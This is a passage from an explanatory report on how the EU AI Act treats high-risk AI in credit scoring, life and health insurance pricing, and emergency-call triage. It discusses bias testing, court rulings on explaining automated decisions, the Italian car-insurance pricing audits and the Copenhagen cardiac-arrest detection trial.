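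Bartlett and colleagues had accounted for credit risk, so the gap they measured came from the margin that lenders added. A European bank could produce the same kind of gap by using a separate model to estimate how high a rate each customer would accept, and that model would not be high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. The Commission's reading fits the text, because the Act mentions pricing in its entry on insurance but not in its entry on credit. The omission is therefore in the Act itself, and changing the guidelines would not be enough to fix it. Discrimination law still applies to such a model, and the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to tell consumers when they have personalised an offer automatically, but nobody has to test the model for bias before using it.

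### Data quality and tests for bias

For systems on the list, Article 10 requires the data behind the model to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The data must also suit the people the system will assess and the place where deployers will use it, so a model fitted to German borrowers may not be good enough for Romanian ones. The provider has to record where the data came from and what it assumes they measure, identify gaps, look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps against them. Article 10 specifically mentions cases where a system's output influences its later input, as when refusals keep a group out of the next training dataset.

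In the thin-file example, the provider would have to notice that half of group B has too little data for a reliable score. It could then obtain other data or advise lenders to assess thin files by hand. Article 10 doesn't say which measure of fairness to use or how large a difference is acceptable. The example shows that a lender can pass two reasonable tests while refusing most of one group's good payers. The technical standard on data might settle both of the questions Article 10 leaves open, but it is still in development.

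To find bias against a group, a provider must usually know who belongs to it. The GDPR restricts the use of what it calls special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 4a, which the European Union added in the Digital Omnibus in place of a narrower rule in Article 10, allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. All of these conditions apply:

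- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical limits prevent reuse, and security measures such as pseudonymisation protect the data;
- only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls;
- nobody else receives or can access the data;
- the provider deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
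- its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not suffice.

Deployers, and providers of other AI systems, may do the same under the same conditions, but Article 4a does not require them to. A bank may therefore check a purchased model on its own customers' data, which might differ from the vendor's. The permission already applies so that providers can prepare for December 2027.

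Sex and age are not special categories of personal data, so a lender needs no special permission to test for the kind of bias that Svea Ekonomi's system had on those traits. Testing for bias by ethnic origin is harder, because European lenders seldom hold that information and Article 4a does not supply it. A lender could ask applicants to volunteer it, but people who fear discrimination have good reason to refuse. It could also estimate origin from names or postcodes, but errors in those estimates would obscure the difference it wants to measure.

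### The refused applicant

Until late 2023, when people asked why they had been refused a loan, the credit agency could say that it had only calculated a score, and the lender could say that it did not know how the score was calculated. The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency (C-634/21). Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are made solely by automated means and significantly affect someone. The court held that calculating a score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency then needs one of three grounds: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

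Four years earlier, Finland's data protection ombudsman had treated Svea Ekonomi's own online credit decisions as automated decisions (European Data Protection Board (EDPB), *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, 2019). The ombudsman ordered the company to explain the logic of its decision to another customer who had complained. The ombudsman also rejected the company's fixed upper age limit for credit, because age alone does not show whether a person can pay.

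On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what such an explanation must contain, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on the agency's automated assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn, in plain and concise terms, which of her data the agency had used and how they had led to the result, and that providing a formula was not enough. It may help to tell the person how different data would have changed the outcome. In the Finnish case, the applicant would have been told that a woman would have got the loan. An agency that invokes trade secrets must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

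Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask the deployer for an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is most useful when a loan officer considers the score but genuinely makes her own decision, because the GDPR rules on automated decisions then do not apply. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It adds less for loans under the Consumer Credit Directive, which excludes mortgages, because consumers can already ask for an explanation and a human review when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing.

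Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in the postponed part. The exemption for systems that predate December 2027, which includes every system in use today, also covers the whole Regulation, not only the high-risk requirements. A private bank can therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 for its current scoring system, now or later, unless it significantly changes the design. An applicant could reply that the postponement was meant to give providers time for technical work, and that explaining a decision to a customer need not wait for that work. The wording favours the bank's argument, so refused applicants would do better to rely on the GDPR for now.

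### Whether banking supervision is enough

Banks argue that they do not need a second set of rules. Supervisors already examine their risk models, and since 2020 the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency for banking rules, has told lenders in its guidelines to guard against bias when they use automated models. A bank also loses money when it misjudges borrowers. The Act partly meets this argument by normally leaving enforcement to financial supervisors and accepting much of a bank's existing governance. The Commission would also use banking law's definition of a material model change to help decide when an old scoring system loses its exemption. When the EBA compared the Act with banking law in 2025, it found no significant contradictions.

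But the main job of banking supervisors is to keep banks solvent, and a model can be safe for the bank while it treats borrowers unequally. In the thin-file example, the lender forgoes €12,000 in profit, which threatens nobody's deposits. Even supervision on behalf of consumers tends to look for loans that a lender should have refused. *Svea Bank receives a remark and an administrative fine* (Finansinspektionen, 2022) describes such a case. Sweden's financial supervisor fined Svea Bank SEK 45 million because Svea Ekonomi, which the bank had since absorbed, had granted loans without considering, among other things, customers' housing costs. A Stockholm court annulled the fine (Kullgren, 2023, *The Administrative Court Annuls The Swedish Financial Supervisory Authority's Decision*), and the dispute went on to appeal. That case was about people getting too much credit, whereas the man who could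 not buy his building materials got too little. An equality ombudsman, rather than a financial supervisor, took up his case after he complained.

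## Insurance pricing and emergency calls

Point 5(c), on life and health insurance, covers pricing as well as risk assessment, unlike the entry on credit. A high enough premium prevents people from getting insurance, just as a refusal does.

### From personal data to a premium

An insurer starts by estimating how much a customer is likely to cost. For life insurance, it combines facts such as the applicant's age, health, family history, habits and occupation with mortality tables, which give the probability of death within a given period. Suppose a policy pays €100,000 if the holder dies within the year, and the insurer puts the probability at 0.2%. The expected cost is €200, and with €50 for expenses and profit the premium is €250. If an illness raises the probability to 2%, the expected cost is €2,000, and the insurer may charge more, exclude some causes of death or refuse to insure the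 applicant. Health insurers do the same with expected medical bills. Machine learning lets both kinds of insurer use more data and divide customers into finer groups.

Insurers hold that people should pay their own expected cost, since otherwise the careful and healthy subsidise everyone else. They also argue that a single price can destroy the market. If 900 healthy people cost €1,000 each a year and 100 ill people cost €11,000 each, a single premium of €2,000 covers everyone. But if half the healthy people find that too expensive and leave, the average cost of those who remain rises to about €2,800, and more healthy people will leave when the premium rises to match.

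Critics answer that individual pricing charges the 100 ill people €11,000 each, which shuts out those who most need cover. Few of them chose their illness, and poor health is more common among people who are already disadvantaged. Better prediction makes this worse, because customers share less risk when an insurer knows more about each person's future costs.

The insurers' second argument depends on whether healthy people can leave. The Netherlands requires residents to buy basic health insurance, bans insurers from varying the premium by health, and compensates insurers that have many customers with high medical costs. The argument is much stronger where insurance is voluntary, as most life insurance is.

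### Sex as a pricing factor

The EU's Court of Justice limited individual pricing on 1 March 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer association Test-Achats (C-236/09). An EU directive of 2004 prohibited differences in premiums and benefits based on sex, but let member states allow them where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining risk factor. The court struck down this exception with effect from 21 December 2012. Without disputing the statistics, it objected that the legislators had chosen equal treatment as the goal and then allowed an exception with no end date.

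A life insurer may therefore no longer charge a man more than a woman under a new contract because men die younger on average. Insurers may still use other factors that differ between the sexes if these are justified in their own right. Car insurers, for example, may price by engine size even if men drive more powerful cars, according to the Commission's guidelines on the ruling. This leaves room for proxies, since a model with enough data on occupation and habits can partly reconstruct an applicant's sex. But insurers may also keep data on sex for purposes such as monitoring their customer base, and they could use it to check for such proxies.

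### What point 5(c) covers

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats an AI system as high-risk if it assesses individuals' risk or sets their premiums for life or health insurance. These categories include accident and sickness cover, private long-term care insurance, some personal pensions, and credit life insurance, which repays a loan if the borrower dies. Public health insurers' AI systems are also high-risk if used for these purposes. Like a benefits office, an insurer must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it.

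Car insurance, home insurance and insurance-based investment products fall outside point 5(c). The Commission also leaves out product design, as long as the system doesn't assess individual applicants. It leaves out claims handling too, even though it concedes that a claims decision may affect what a customer gets from the policy. A model that adds €20 to a health insurance premium is therefore high-risk, while one that classifies a €50,000 operation as outside the policy terms is not. The wording of point 5(c) supports excluding claims handling, because checking a claim is neither risk assessment nor pricing, but refusing the claim may well do more allocational harm than raising the premium.

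Existing insurance law still applies to AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, including those used to price car and home insurance. In an opinion of 6 August 2025, EIOPA (2025), the EU's supervisory authority for insurance and pensions, explained to national supervisors how that law applies. The opinion adds no new rules, as DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) points out. EIOPA reported in 2024 that 50% of the non-life insurers it surveyed used AI, against 24% of life insurers. In its February 2026 survey, about two-thirds of European insurers were using or piloting generative AI, mostly as proofs of concept.

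In its consultation draft, EIOPA had asked insurers to treat customers fairly, explain results meaningfully, govern their data and keep records (*EIOPA Consults on Its Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management*). Responding to the draft, AAE (2025), the association of Europe's actuaries, warned that AI in car or home insurance might affect access to essential services and that a claims decision can have life-altering financial consequences. It asked whether such cases needed stricter governance. Supervisors can now question a car insurer about fairness, but the AI Act does not require the insurer to notify its customers or register its model.

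### Birthplace and the price of car insurance

The best public evidence of unequal insurance pricing in Europe comes from car insurance, which is not on the Act's high-risk list. Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, invented 2,160 driver profiles that varied by sex, birthplace, age, city of residence, car, mileage and claims history. They entered the profiles on a popular comparison website in July 2020 and collected 19,608 quotes from nine insurers.

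They then compared profiles that differed in a single trait. If *s* is the driver's birthplace and *x* is everything else, a pricing formula *f* that ignores birthplace gives the same price, *f*(*s*, *x*) = *f*(*s′*, *x*), for any two birthplaces *s* and *s′*. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness. The team also repeated some queries unchanged to see how much quotes varied by chance.

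*Testing software for non-discrimination* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise in January 2024 with 7,680 queries. The table shows how much more a driver was quoted than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan, measured as the median difference in the average of the five cheapest quotes.

| Driver's birthplace | July 2020 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | €7 | €2 |
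| Naples | €53 | €113 |
| Romania | €39 | not tested |
| Ghana | €84 | not tested |
| Laos | €78 | not tested |
| Morocco | not tested | €252 |
| China | not tested | €128 |
| Same query repeated | €0 | €0 |

The two studies used different mixes of profiles, so the larger figure for Naples doesn't prove that the surcharge grew. But both found that insurers charged some drivers more because of where they were born. In extreme cases in 2020, a driver born in Laos would have paid €1,000 more than one born in Milan.

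When Italy's anti-discrimination office investigated such surcharges around 2010, one insurer said that it used birthplace as a proxy for the country where the driver had obtained a licence, because people who learned under other traffic rules were a greater risk. This defence is weak because an insurer can ask where a driver got the licence, and the explanation cannot account for surcharges on people born in Naples. Only 69 citizens of Laos lived in Italy at the time of the first audit, so no insurer could have derived a reliable surcharge from their accidents. Four of the nine insurers appeared to use neither birthplace nor sex, which suggests that insurers can operate without them.

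Fabris and colleagues found no consistent advantage for men or women, but many pairs of quotes differed widely in one direction or the other. In the pairs where women fared worst on the cheapest quote, the insurer that had offered the man his best price was usually missing from the woman's results. Young drivers also saw fewer offers, with an average of 7.1 at age 18 and 9.8 at 32. An audit of each insurer's formula would not detect this inequality, because it arises from which quotes the website shows.

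Both teams worked from outside and could not see whether machine learning or a simple table of tariffs had produced a quote. Adding car insurance to point 5 might therefore not have covered all of these systems. Italy's insurance supervisor had already urged companies in 2014 to stop using country of birth, and Rondina and colleagues point to an EU directive that prohibits surcharges for nationality. The Act would have added a duty on providers to look for the bias themselves.

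A test that changes one trait at a time also misses proxies, which are harder to test for. UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* reports that Fei Huang, a researcher in Sydney, found no proxy discrimination at any of 34 Illinois insurers when using a common formula for statistical error, but found it at all 34 after correcting the formula. The data were neighbourhood averages with inferred demographics, and Huang presents the result as an illustration of the method rather than a finding about the companies. An insurer may therefore pass a test because of a technical choice that few outsiders would notice.

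There is little direct evidence on whether AI pricing of life and health insurance in Europe treats groups unequally. Premiums often depend on medical questionnaires or examinations, so researchers cannot easily collect thousands of quotes for invented people. The case for point 5(c) rests mainly on how much is at stake for applicants and on evidence from related fields such as credit and car insurance.

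### Recognising cardiac arrest by telephone

Researchers have run better experiments on emergency calls. When a person's heart stops, bystanders can keep blood flowing to the brain by pressing on the chest until an ambulance arrives. A dispatcher who recognises the cardiac arrest can talk the caller through this. But the caller may be panicking or in another room, and the patient may gasp for some time after collapsing, which can be mistaken for breathing. Dispatchers miss up to a quarter of cases during the first call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review.

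Copenhagen's emergency service tested software from the Danish company Corti that transcribes calls and estimates the probability of cardiac arrest. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, 2019) ran it on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, 918 of them about a cardiac arrest. When both the software and the dispatcher recognised the arrest, the software was typically at least ten seconds faster. The software then ran on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019, with similar accuracy.

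| | Dispatchers, 2014 | Software, 2014 | Dispatchers, 2018–19 | Software, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 72% | 84% | 78% | 85% |
| Other calls correctly classed as no arrest | 98.8% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 33% | 21% | 56% | 18% |

The result in the last row follows from how rare cardiac arrest is. In the live period, the software processed 169,049 calls, 1,110 of which were for cardiac arrests. It recognised 85% of these, or about 940, but also wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other 168,000 calls, or about 4,400. Fewer than one in five of its alarms was therefore for a real arrest, although it classified 97% of calls correctly.

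*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial on live emergency calls. When the software suspected a cardiac arrest, the trial randomly determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Among the calls that turned out to be cardiac arrests, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Dispatchers were no faster with the alert, and they gave instructions for chest compressions in a similar share of calls (65% with the alert and 62% without).

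### Why a more accurate model need not help

Part of the explanation is that the alerts had little room to improve recognition. Without them, dispatchers recognised nine in ten of the arrests that the software flagged, missing only 32 of 336. The team had planned the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, slightly more than was possible on these calls even if dispatchers had acted on every alert. The result therefore rules out a large benefit, but the alerts may still help modestly.

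Dispatchers also had reasons to doubt the alerts, most of which were false. The tool did not explain its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes, so a dispatcher could not tell whether a telling phrase or a misheard word had triggered an alert. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have trained dispatchers more and that the software needed to raise fewer false alarms.

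If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, about 28 for each additional arrest. That is an increase of only 2.7% in such journeys, which may be acceptable, but an ambulance sent to a false alarm is unavailable to someone else. The trial did not measure survival, so it does not show whether the benefit of recognising more arrests outweighs the harm of sending more ambulances to false alarms.

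Average accuracy can also hide differences between groups. In the 2014 recordings, the software recognised 85% of cardiac arrests in men and 83% in women, and it outperformed dispatchers for both. But neither Copenhagen study compared callers by accent or first language, and according to the earlier one, the software needed testing in other languages. The tool works from a transcript, so speech recognition errors can cause it to fail. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues found that five leading commercial systems got an average of 35% of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones. Speech recognition has improved greatly since, but an emergency centre would still need figures for its own callers.

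Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, can be biased even when the words are recorded correctly. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases and changed only the patient's social description. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Newer models may do better, and the experiment is a useful template for testing them.

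### What point 5(d) covers

Software like Copenhagen's is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines because it helps classify calls, even though a person makes the decision. The same applies to a tool that ranks waiting calls, a chatbot that judges the urgency of a mental health crisis, and a system that tells a fire service where to send crews. The guidelines exclude general disaster forecasts, training simulators and hospital appointment systems from this category.

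Transcription software is also excluded, even if it picks out relevant keywords, as long as it doesn't evaluate or classify the call. The distinction is thin, because a transcript that highlights "not breathing" steers the dispatcher's attention much as an alert does. A transcript can also mislead if the software garbles the words of a caller with a foreign accent. A transcription module inside a system that classifies calls is covered with the rest of that system, but a centre that buys the tool separately gets none of the Act's assurances about how accurately it transcribes different callers.

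Some triage tools are medical devices. Software that detects cardiac arrest could well be one, because it looks for a medical condition in a particular patient. If EU device law also requires an outside body to assess such a tool, the tool is high-risk on that basis, and the Act's requirements apply to it only from 2 August 2028. Other emergency triage tools come under point 5(d).

### What the Act asks of an emergency centre

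Under Article 9, the provider must identify the risks the system poses in normal use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. It must first try to remove a risk through design, then control what it cannot remove, and finally inform users and, where appropriate, train them. For the Copenhagen software, the obvious risks are missed cardiac arrests and false alarms, but dispatchers may also take the absence of an alert to mean that there is no cardiac arrest, although the software misses 15% of them. The provider must test the system before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and consider effects on children and other vulnerable groups. The average patient in the trial was 70, so the trial provides little evidence about children.

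Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not specify one. The provider must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured in the instructions for use. A centre told only that the system "recognises 85% of cardiac arrests" would not expect four in five alerts to be false, so it should also ask for the share of false alerts. The system must also withstand faults, for example through backups. In Copenhagen, the servers could not handle the load during the trial, and a quarter of calls went unanalysed. However, Article 15 covers the accuracy of the software alone, so a provider could comply with a tool that does not improve the results dispatchers achieve when using it.

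Human oversight is meant to close this gap. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Copenhagen had the opposite problem. Dispatchers could ignore the alerts, and in 22 confirmed cardiac arrests they failed to recognise the arrest even though the system had alerted them. Under Article 26, the dispatch centre must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For dispatchers, that means knowing how often alerts are right and what to do when they receive one.

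Under the trial's protocol, dispatchers who accepted an alert were to send an ambulance and a physician immediately. They could instead ask again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, which takes seconds and doesn't tie up a crew if the alert is false. In the 2014 recordings, dispatchers who asked about consciousness were far more likely to recognise the cardiac arrests that the software had detected, though this doesn't prove that asking made the difference.

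The centre needs records to learn whether any of this works. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, so that the provider and the centre can trace risks and monitor performance. Blomberg and colleagues could calculate the 54 missed opportunities because the system had stored the time of every alert, including those it did not show, and because they could match calls with Denmark's national cardiac arrest register. Logs of alerts alone would not have revealed the arrests that the software missed. The Act does not expressly require matching calls with patient outcomes, but a centre that never does so will know little about its most dangerous errors.

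The centre must monitor the system according to the instructions and pass relevant information to the provider. If the centre has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and alert the provider and the market surveillance authority. It therefore needs dispatchers who can work without the software. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, under a written plan. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for this plan, three months before the rules begin.

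Article 73 deals with serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A centre that identifies one must immediately tell the provider, then the authority. The provider must report the incident once it establishes a link with the system or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the centre became aware of the incident. For a death, suspicion of a link is enough and the limit is 10 days. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. For medical devices, only breaches of fundamental rights are reported this way, since device law has its own reporting rules.

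These rules suit insurance fairly well. If a life insurer discovers that its model sets higher premiums for men because of their sex, it has found a breach of EU equality law, which the provider must report. The rules are harder to apply to a missed cardiac arrest. The definition includes harm that a system "directly or indirectly" leads to, but most people whose hearts stop outside hospital die even with prompt help, and a dispatcher who misses an arrest might have missed it without the software too. At 85% accuracy, the Copenhagen software would have missed about 170 arrests over the 16 months. Reporting each of them would overwhelm the authority with errors that the provider had declared in advance. But if the provider reported none, a fault that affected only callers with a particular accent could go unnoticed.
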